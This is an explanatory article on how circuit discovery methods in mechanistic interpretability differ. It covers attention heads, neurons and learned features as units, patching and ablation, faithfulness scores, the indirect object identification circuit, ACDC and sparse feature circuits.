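# How circuit discovery methods differ: units, edges, local and global validity, and superposition

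## What a circuit is and the four questions that divide the methods

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, but training sets the numbers inside it, and nobody writes down the steps that turn an input into an output. Researchers try to recover those steps. They often present their findings as a circuit, which is a graph of units and connections that make up part of the network. A circuit is meant to explain something the network does, such as completing a sentence with the right name or recognising a car in a photograph.

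The word "circuit" covers a wide range of objects. Its units may be whole attention heads, single neurons, or learned features that are not individual components of the network. Its connections may be weights read directly from the network, or scores from an experiment on a chosen set of prompts. Two circuits for the same behaviour can therefore represent quite different claims.

### The parts of a transformer

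Most circuit research now deals with transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the token that comes next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a way of describing the architecture that later work on circuits has largely kept. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer takes the current contents of the stream as its input, through a linear map, and adds its output back in. The stream at any depth is therefore a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,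 a survey of the field, write as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 is the starting vector, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the contributions of layer k's two parts, an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step whose scale factor depends on the input. After the last layer, one more linear map turns the stream into a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable next token.

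Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. For the token at position t, a head computes an attention weight for that position and each earlier one, takes a vector from each position in proportion to its weight, and adds the total to the stream at t. Elhage and colleagues rewrote this as two operations that use separate matrices:

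output at t = Σ A(t, t′) · W_O W_V x(t′), summed over positions t′

A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

The second line is the QK circuit, named after the head's query and key matrices, and it determines which tokens the head attends to. The product W_O W_V in the first line is the OV circuit, named after the output and value matrices, and it determines what the head copies from those tokens. In these two names, "circuit" means half of a head, which is narrower than its general meaning. The separation limits what a head can do. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a one-layer model without MLPs, a single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because what it copies from "keep" cannot depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at".

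The separation also makes possible a technique that several circuit discovery methods use. They run the model once to record every head's attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. In an attention-only model, this makes the logits a linear function of the tokens, which is easy to decompose. However, the frozen model can't be used to explain why the heads attended where they did.

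MLP layers work on each position separately. A first matrix expands the stream's vector, typically to four times its length. Each entry of the longer vector then passes through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and a second matrix brings the result back to the size of the stream. The entries of the longer vector are called neurons. The value of a neuron, or of any other unit, on a given input is called its activation.

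### The definition of 2020 and its loosening

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave the first definition of a circuit, in a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. It defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network. The nodes are neurons or directions, where a direction is any weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. The edges join nodes in adjacent layers and keep the network's own weights. If W is the weight matrix between two layers, the edge between directions n₁ and n₂ has weight n₁Wn₂ᵀ.

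Under this definition, a researcher finds a circuit by reading weights. For example, one neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars using positive weights from window detectors at the top of its field of view and from wheel detectors at the bottom. Neurons that detect curves get their input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, and detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights. Olah and colleagues tested their explanation of the curve circuit by using it to set all the weights by hand. The handmade neurons behaved much like the originals, though the originals also had many smaller weights whose role the researchers did not understand.

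Transformers made this harder, because the connection between two units at different positions depends on which positions the attention heads attend to, and that changes with every prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) observe in *Circuit Tracing*, an Anthropic paper, that parts of the literature have since relaxed the definition. "Circuit" now often means any subgraph of network components whose edges have scores from an attribution or an intervention. An attribution calculates how much one unit contributed to another or to the output. An intervention changes a unit's value and measures the effect. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use the looser definition in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Their nodes are typically attention heads or whole MLP layers, and their edges are "abstract objects that reflect information flow". An edge in this looser sense is the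 result of a measurement and can change with the inputs and the type of intervention the researcher chose, whereas an edge in the 2020 sense is a number in the network.

### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

The standard example of the looser kind is a circuit for indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should answer "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research looked for the attention heads responsible in GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. According to *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024), some heads detect that "John" has already occurred, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and the name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the end of the sentence. Wang and colleagues measured the model's performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit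 of "John". A positive difference means the model prefers the right name, and a larger one means a stronger preference.

To find out whether a head matters, a researcher ablates it by replacing its output with a value that carries either no information about the current prompt or the wrong information. The simplest replacement is zero. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a dataset. A third option is to insert the value the head takes on a counterfactual prompt, such as the same sentence with the names exchanged. Researchers usually call this activation patching, although some use the term for every kind of replacement. Mueller and colleagues base their benchmark on counterfactual patching and cite the argument that it gives a unit only values it would really take on some input, whereas a zero may lie far outside the unit's normal range. The choice of counterfactual also affects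 what the experiment measures. If the altered prompt replaces one of the names with a random new one, the experiment measures how the model prefers the right name to a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name.

Ablation also serves to test a whole circuit. The researcher ablates everything outside it and measures how much of the model's performance remains. Mueller and colleagues define this quantity, the circuit's faithfulness, as

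faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the performance measure, usually the logit difference, and "empty" stands for the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means that it matches the full model. In the example from GPT-2 small, Yao and Prakash give an average logit difference of 3.56 for the full model and a gap of 0.46 between model and circuit, so the circuit alone reaches 3.10. If the fully ablated model favours neither name, m(empty) is 0 and the faithfulness is 3.10 / 3.56, or 0.87. Had the empty model still leaned towards the right name by 0.5, the same circuit would score 2.60 / 3.06, or 0.85.

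Faithfulness can fall below 0 or rise above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of how models parse ambiguous sentences, reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer. Whether such components belong in the circuit depends on what the researcher wants to explain, so Mueller and colleagues compute two scores. Both use faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's edges to all of them. The first is the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards methods that find the components that help. The second is the area between the curve and the line at 1, which penalises a circuit for overshooting the model as much as for falling short.

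Other papers use "faithfulness" for different measurements. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of the model and of the circuit, so a perfect circuit scores 0. Each of its 75 circuits scored better than all 100 random sets of edges of the same size, a comparison with chance that is useful on any scale. Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the formula is the same. Joseph Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor details of the ablation can change faithfulness a good deal.

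For a companion measure, completeness, the researcher ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores completeness on the same scale as faithfulness. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, meaning that it performs as well as the full model on its own and that the model does nothing useful without it. Low faithfulness suggests that the circuit is missing parts. If the model still performs well after the circuit is ablated, that suggests another route through the network can do the same job.

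Both measures assess only the final output. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) points out that neither guarantees that a circuit reflects the model's internal steps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) demonstrated a related problem by exhaustively searching candidate circuits of logic gates for tiny MLPs that had learned simple logical functions. It found several incompatible circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, so a perfect score does not single out one circuit as the explanation.

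Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for the stronger property, that an explanation uses the same internal steps as the model. They test it by disturbing units partway through the computation and comparing the effects on later units and the output with the circuit's predictions. This test is especially important for their work because they study a substitute trained to imitate the original model's MLP layers, which can produce the same outputs through different steps.

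### Polysemanticity and superposition

None of these tests requires knowing what a unit means. Olah and colleagues hoped that individual neurons would have clear meanings. Many did, but others were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. A unit with a single meaning is monosemantic. Their best-known polysemantic neuron, 4e:55 in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite it as strongly as possible contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bodies, with no sign of a trait common to all three. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret, because the single weight between two neurons with five meanings each represents 25 possible connections between meanings.

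The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network has use for more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept by a pattern across many neurons and lets the patterns overlap. Olah and colleagues found a clear example in InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron for cars and the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This does little damage as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same image, because later layers can still distinguish them. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, since they have also arisen in networks that had enough neurons for every concept. Much recent work on circuits nevertheless assumes superposition and trains a second network to separate the overlapping patterns into features. Each feature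 is a direction in activation space that is active on few inputs and is meant to represent one concept.

### Four questions about a circuit

In their review of earlier methods, Ameisen and colleagues list four questions that distinguish approaches to circuits: whether the units are globally interpretable, whether the edges are interpretable, whether the circuit as a whole is a global or a locally valid description, and whether the approach "naturally addresses" superposition.

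A unit is globally interpretable if it has one meaning that holds on all inputs. Ameisen and colleagues contrast a monosemantic feature with an entire attention head, which does many different things across the text a model handles. For example, the label "name mover" describes certain heads in GPT-2 small well on sentences about Mary and John. But the experiments behind the label used only sentences of that type, so they do not show what the same heads do in a recipe or computer code.

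Methods differ in whether their edges are linear attributions or the results of complex nonlinear interventions. If earlier units affect a later one linearly, the later unit's input is the sum of its incoming edges, and a researcher can say what share each edge supplied. A patching experiment measures the total change in the output after one replacement, and that change may have passed through many nonlinear steps. The effect of patching two units together may therefore differ from the sum of the effects of patching each alone. An edge found by patching is good evidence that a connection matters, but it gives no simple rule for how the connection works.

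The question of global or local validity concerns which inputs a circuit's edges hold for. Barez and colleagues distinguish two lines of research that answer it differently. In one, researchers define a capability by a dataset of prompts and look for the components that reproduce the model's performance on it, as with the circuit for indirect object identification. In the other, they trace how the model arrived at its answer to a single prompt. Neither approach ensures that a circuit is globally valid in the full sense, which requires its edges to hold for every input.

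Methods also differ in how they handle superposition. Some use heads or neurons as units, even if each one mixes several concepts. Others first try to separate the concepts, by learning features or by some other decomposition. This choice also affects the answers to the other questions, because overlapping concepts are a suspected main cause when neurons have no single meaning and when weights are hard to read.

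Ameisen and colleagues describe the ideal circuit as "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid". They call this the field's North Star and say their own method falls short of it because the graph it produces is only locally valid.

### Interpretable units without global validity, and the reverse

A circuit can be made of clear concepts without being a general explanation, as the method of Ameisen and colleagues shows. Its units are features from a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to stand in for the model's MLP layers. The method produces an attribution graph, which records how the features active on one prompt contributed to each other and to the output. In the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" excite features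 for saying the first letter of each, and these in turn excite a feature for saying "DAG". The labels make this graph easy to follow, but it describes only what happened on this prompt.

The edges apply only to that prompt. Each has the weight a × w, where a is the earlier feature's activation on this prompt and w is the sum over all routes from that feature to the later one, including routes through attention heads. The method freezes the attention weights at their values for this prompt. On a different prompt, a and w can both change, and a strong edge may vanish. In the graph, the word "National" also has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the heads attend, which a graph with frozen attention cannot show.

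InceptionV1 is the opposite case. The weights into and out of neuron 4e:55 are the same for every input image, so the edges of a circuit drawn through it are literally globally valid, and each edge is a plain multiplication. But a positive weight from this neuron to one in the next layer could be there for cat faces, car fronts or cat legs, and we can't tell which from the weight alone.

Having both properties is harder than having either one. The features of Ameisen and colleagues have connections that are the same on every prompt, but the researchers found most of these connections hard to understand, partly because two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes circuits that are "global rather than datapoint dependent" and whose units can be as small as a single neuron. However,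 these circuits come from training new language models with few nonzero weights, so the circuits explain those models and not the ones already in use.

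## Attention heads, layers and neurons as the units of a circuit

The simplest units for a circuit are a network's own layers, attention heads and neurons. Researchers don't have to train anything to find them, and can test each one in turn because there is a fixed number of them. These units also involve no approximation, because the residual stream is a sum and the outputs of the heads and MLPs together account for everything the layers add to it. Learned features, by contrast, usually leave part of the activations unexplained.

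The drawback of these units is that one unit may do several unrelated jobs. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, compares units by size. A model has few layers, so even a slow method can test them all, but knowing that a layer matters reveals little about what happens inside it. A neuron is much smaller, and its activation is a single number, but many neurons each respond to several unrelated things. Grouping neurons doesn't solve this, because a layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups, too many to search, and none of them is guaranteed to correspond to a concept.

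Attention heads are smaller than layers and larger than neurons. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, compared with 36,864 MLP neurons. Heads are the parts that move information from one token to another, which many tasks require. However, a head's output is a vector that can carry different information on different inputs, and Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues describe heads as "almost always polysemantic".

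### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known circuit made of heads is the one for indirect object identification. In this task, the model should end the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built a dataset of these sentences from 15 templates, 100 first names and 20 common words for places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 examples.

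They searched for connections with a technique they call path patching, which measures the direct effect of one head on another. Suppose the question is whether head A affects head B:

1. Record all activations on the original sentence and on a second sentence from the same template with three unrelated names. The second sentence has the same grammar but no repeated name, so it lacks the information the task depends on.
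2. Run the original sentence again with A's output taken from the second one. Keep every other head at its original value, let the MLPs recompute, and note the input that B would now receive.
3. Run the original sentence once more, changing only that input to B, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

A large fall means the connection from A to B matters for the task. The receiver can also be the final output, which Wang and colleagues tested first. Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer.head), raised the logit difference through a direct path to the output. On average, these heads gave "Mary" 0.59 of their attention. Wang and colleagues also passed names through the heads' OV matrices to see what the heads would copy. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They called these three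 heads name mover heads.

The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". What a head attends to depends on its query, a vector computed at the current position, and path patching into the name movers' queries pointed to four earlier heads. These attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject of the sentence. They send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. By patching in outputs from altered sentences, the researchers could reverse each signal separately, and they found that the result was close to a sum:

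logit difference ≈ 2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok

S_pos is 1 when the position signal is the original one and −1 when it is reversed. S_tok is 1 for the original name signal, −1 when it is reversed, and 0 for an unrelated name. The formula gives position more than twice as much weight as the name. It predicts 3.30 for the unaltered model, compared with a measured 3.55, and −3.30 when both signals are reversed, compared with a measured −3.16.

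Tracing the S-inhibition heads' inputs back one more step led to heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role on this task |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and write down its position |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that information to find the first "John", and also write down its position |
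| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signals to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly copy names, and matter chiefly when the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find backup heads. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads made up for the loss. A researcher who looked only at the output would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

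The circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.87, but Wang and colleagues did not consider that sufficient. They also tested completeness by removing the same set of heads from both the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still performed alike. The gaps were small when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. When they searched for the worst sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, compared with a logit difference of only 3.56 for the full model. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and they could not explain what the circuit was missing.

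A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, whereas the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. The smaller circuit was therefore more faithful by this measure, but removing heads at random quickly showed that it was incomplete.

All these tests left the MLP layers running. Ablating every MLP after the first layer moves the logit difference to −1.1, so the model prefers the wrong name. The circuit explains how heads route the names, but it relies on MLPs whose function it does not describe. The circuit has nevertheless become a standard reference. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task partly because its findings could be compared with the known circuit.

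### Automating the search with ACDC

Researchers found this circuit through a long series of manual patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) observed in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that several research groups had followed the same routine. They chose a behaviour with a dataset and a performance measure, decided how large the units should be, and then patched until they had removed as many units and connections as possible. The algorithm ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the last step.

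It needs a graph G of the model's units and edges, a set of prompts that show the behaviour, a matching set of corrupted prompts that don't, and a threshold τ. It then works as follows:

1. Start with a subgraph H that contains every edge of G, and order the units from the output back to the input.
2. At each unit, take the incoming edges one at a time. Replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt, and call the result H_new.
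3. Delete the edge permanently if D(G‖H_new) − D(G‖H) < τ, and restore it otherwise. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the model and the subgraph.
4. Continue until every unit has had its turn. The remaining edges are the circuit.

For example, with τ at 0.05, ACDC deletes an edge if removing it raises the divergence from 0.20 to 0.22, but keeps it if the divergence rises to 0.30. A higher threshold therefore produces a smaller circuit.

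Conmy and colleagues checked ACDC's results against circuits that people had already found. For prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. For indirect object identification, one run on 50 sentences from a single template took eight minutes on one GPU and returned nine heads, which were enough to do the task. All nine were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found.

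That run missed the negative name movers. Conmy and colleagues recovered them only after lowering the threshold to about 0.004, which kept 443 of 32,923 edges and added several heads the original study had not documented. When they had ACDC maximise the logit difference, it did not find the negative heads at any threshold, because removing a head that lowers the logit difference improves the score.

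The choice of measure affects the rest of the circuit too. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC separates the edges of a hand-found circuit from all others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For indirect object identification, ACDC scored 0.87 using the divergence and 0.59 using the logit difference. For the prompts about years, it scored 0.85 and 0.46. They warn that the hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard, because their creators probably included some unnecessary edges and missed some important ones.

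ACDC finds edges and leaves the researcher to work out what each unit does. The size of the units also limits how much a circuit shows about their functions. In a small model that completes Python documentation, head 1.4 has two different functions at two different token positions. Conmy and colleagues treated each head as one unit across all positions, so their circuit included the head but did not show that it has two functions.

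### What a head's label covers

A label that correctly describes an attention head on one kind of input may not show what the head does on another. Wang and colleagues tested the label "name mover" only on names, including when they passed inputs through the heads' OV matrices. When they ran GPT-2 small on repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the regular, backup and negative name movers also affected the prediction of the next token, which was usually not a name. Similarly, earlier work had described induction heads as continuing a repeated sequence, so that after "A B … A" they predict B, but in the circuit for names, the model uses their output to locate the first "John".

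A head's label can change a lot once researchers study the head on ordinary text, as happened with the negative name mover 10.7. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied this head on a large collection of web pages and found that it lowers a token's logit when earlier layers already predict that token and the token has appeared before in the text. In "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers predict a second "love". The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. The head does the same thing when it lowers the logit of the correct name in the sentences about Mary and John.

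To measure how much of the head this explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything it does except copy suppression. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from ablating the head's direct effect altogether:

effect explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head ablated)

The result was 76.9 per cent, averaged over the web text. The study also helps explain why ablating the name movers did so little damage. Without them, earlier layers no longer predict "Mary" as strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. This accounts for 39 per cent of the compensation in that experiment.

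Head 10.7 seems unusual in having one main role. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected the ten learned features most closely associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. They estimate that at least 90 per cent of the heads are polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated roles. The estimate depends on human judgement about which features belong together, but most heads would still be polysemantic even after a generous allowance for error.

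Some labels do carry over to other tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the circuit for names with one for questions about the colours of objects. Mostly the same heads served as movers and induction heads in both. The inhibition heads were also active on the colour questions, but their signal was noisy and did not help the movers produce the answer. Intervening to make these heads behave as they do on names raised the model's accuracy dramatically. A head can thus be active on a new task without performing the function its label describes, which only an experiment on that task will reveal.

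Even on the original task, a label may oversimplify a head's role, because a computation can be spread over several heads and the circuit can differ from one prompt to the next.

### Labels in a larger model

Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how it gets from the content of the right answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D. This step is hard for smaller models. On a standard benchmark, Chinchilla picked the right letter 68 per cent of the time, while a version with 7 billion parameters scored 26 per cent, about chance.

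Lieberum and colleagues calculated each component's direct contribution to the logit of the right letter. They found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80 per cent of the total positive contribution. They then patched in the outputs of all 45 from a question with a different right answer. This recovered most of the model's performance on the new answer, so the components control which letter it chooses.

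The researchers sorted the heads by where they attend. The most interesting group, the correct letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and raise that letter's logit. Reducing their queries and keys (the vectors a head compares to decide where to attend) to three dimensions did not hurt performance. This suggested that the three dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second option".

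That explanation is incomplete, because it doesn't work equally well for all labels. Changing the punctuation between the options or removing the introduction made little difference. But when random capital letters replaced A, B, C and D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss they should have accounted for. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly at the task and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

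Lieberum and colleagues therefore say their names for these quantities are correct only "to a first approximation". They expect the differences between labels to matter for unusual inputs, such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D. "Correct letter head" describes well what these heads do on ordinary questions with options A to D, and Lieberum and colleagues do not apply the description more widely.

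In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) separate finding out what a network represents from finding out what operations it performs, two aims that such labels tend to merge. The patching experiments on Chinchilla give good evidence about the operation, which is to find a label and copy it, but much weaker evidence about what the heads use to find the right label.

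### Five meanings of "monosemantic"

Whether a head or neuron counts as monosemantic depends partly on the definition. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, identifies five criteria that researchers use:

- The unit is active on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- Its behaviour has a short description in ordinary language.
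- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- It cannot be split into smaller components.

A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. McDougall and colleagues' examples for head 10.7 include sentences about Adobe passwords, a university in Beijing and cocaine. Someone looking for a common subject would call the head polysemantic. But the short description "lowers the logit of a repeated word that the model is about to predict" covers most of what the head does.

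A feature can also miss instances of a pattern and still fulfill its causal role. Kissane and colleagues examined a feature that supports the prediction "board" when an earlier passage makes it likely, such as when "black" was followed by "board" earlier in the text and now appears again. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where the pattern occurred but the feature stayed inactive. In all of them "board" was the wrong prediction, often because the text contained a stronger pattern for another word, so staying inactive suited the feature's role.

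The same study found hundreds of such features, each for a different token. A head that only continued repeated sequences would have one causal role and a short description, but it could still be split into separate parts for tokens such as "board" and "ley".

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that a unit is monosemantic if it meets only two conditions: it corresponds to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further doesn't improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. Under the second condition, whether the repeating head counts as monosemantic depends on what is being explained. Splitting it into hundreds of parts doesn't help explain how the model repeats phrases, but it does help explain why the model wrote "board" in one sentence. According to the paper, the other criteria either provide inconclusive evidence or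 describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. Ease of understanding can conflict with the definition because, as *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, a structurally well-defined unit may still draw distinctions that match no human category.

A short description is the easiest criterion to test automatically. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets out the general form of such tests. One program writes a description of the unit from some examples, and another uses it to predict the unit's activity on new ones. The score is

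lift = average score with the description − average score without it

A positive lift means that the description carries information about the unit, but the unit may also respond to things the description leaves out. For example, the description "cat faces" would help predict the activity of neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which also responds to the fronts of cars. A test set with few cars would hardly reveal that the description is incomplete.

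For name movers, the first of the two defining conditions is harder to establish. The experiments on indirect object identification show that the heads have a causal role in sentences with two names. To show that the heads correspond to a single variable in the model's computation as a whole, researchers would have to study them on general text, as McDougall and colleagues did for head 10.7.

### When coarse units are enough

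Many purposes don't require monosemantic units, and larger units take fewer runs to test. Ablating each head of GPT-2 small once takes 144 runs, while doing the same for its MLP neurons takes more than 36,000. The gap matters more in large models, where each run also takes more compute. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues recommend starting with whole layers and similar units when a researcher does not know where in a model something happens. They add that layers are sometimes detailed enough on their own, for example to trace the broad flow of information or to edit a fact that a model has learned. Lieberum and colleagues' study of Chinchilla supports using larger units to save compute, since they narrowed this very large model down to 45 components with existing methods.

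A coarse circuit can also guide more detailed work. Kissane and colleagues used the known circuit for names to choose which layers to examine with learned features. A network's own parts are not always coarse, however. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports circuits of neurons about as small as circuits of learned features.

Researchers can also use heads to predict a model's behaviour. The circuit for indirect object identification rules out the name that occurs twice, so it should struggle when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John hands something over. GPT-2 small then ranked "John" above the correct answer, "Mary", 23 per cent of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the model made this mistake only 0.4 per cent of the time, so the extra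 length did not cause the mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

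## Learned features as the units of a circuit

Researchers train a second network to separate the concepts that heads and neurons mix. This network has many more units than the model's activations have dimensions, and it is trained to use only a few units at a time. These units are the learned features, and researchers call the whole set a dictionary.

Work on circuits commonly uses three kinds of dictionary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to reproduce a model's activations, a transcoder learns to imitate one MLP layer, and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) learns to imitate all the MLP layers together.

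### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE takes a vector x of activations from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, and tries to rebuild it from a small number of features. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up the directions of the active features:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = Σ f_i v_i + b, summed over features i

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

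Here f_i is the activation of feature i, v_i is its direction, x̂ is the rebuilt vector, and the b terms are learned constants. The first part of the loss is the squared error between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second part penalises the total activation, weighted by λ. Suppose switching on one more feature at a strength of 2 would reduce the squared error by 0.5. This lowers the loss if λ is 0.1, because the penalty rises by only 0.2, but raises it if λ is 0.5, because the penalty rises by 1. A larger λ therefore leads to fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

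The directions v_i all have length 1. Otherwise, the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

An SAE is trained without concept labels, so researchers work out what a feature means after training, usually by reading the texts on which it is most active and checking which output tokens it makes more likely.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) made the first major use of SAEs for circuits in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer in the language model Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, but the features still left between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. They treated this remainder, x − x̂, as an extra unit at each place. The features and this error unit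 add up to exactly x, so including them all leaves the model's computation unchanged.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers paired each sentence with one whose subject had the opposite number, and asked how much the model's preference would change if a single feature took its value from the other sentence. Running the model once for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the effect from a gradient:

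estimated effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (a_other − a)

Here a is the feature's activation, a_other is its activation on the other sentence, and m measures the model's preference between the two verb forms. If the activation would rise from 0 to 3 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is 1.2. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all the features. The estimate assumes that the effect changes linearly with the activation, and it was too low for some units in the earliest layers. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activations. They kept every feature and error unit whose effect passed a threshold, and then selected connections in a similar way.

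In the resulting circuits, fewer than 100 units accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Ablating a few units from the feature circuits eliminated the model's ability to do the task, while the neuron circuits required ablating hundreds. Crowdworkers also rated the features as much easier to interpret than neurons, and rated features in the circuits higher than randomly chosen ones.

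Part of this success depends on the error units, which have no interpretation. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error units from the circuits, performance fell severely. Removing the error units for the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. A circuit small enough to label by hand could also leave out most of the behaviour. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the 86-unit circuit that the researchers labelled had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

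The labelled circuit shows a plausible mechanism. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundaries of the clause "that the managers like" and carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model has to choose the verb.

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to change a model's behaviour. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. On a balanced test set, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession 61.9 per cent of the time and their gender 87.4 per cent of the time. The researchers found a circuit of 67 features, inspected them, and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promote words associated with women. Ablating those 55 raised accuracy on profession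 to 88.5 per cent and reduced the match with gender to 54.0 per cent, close to chance. They gave up on repeating this with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

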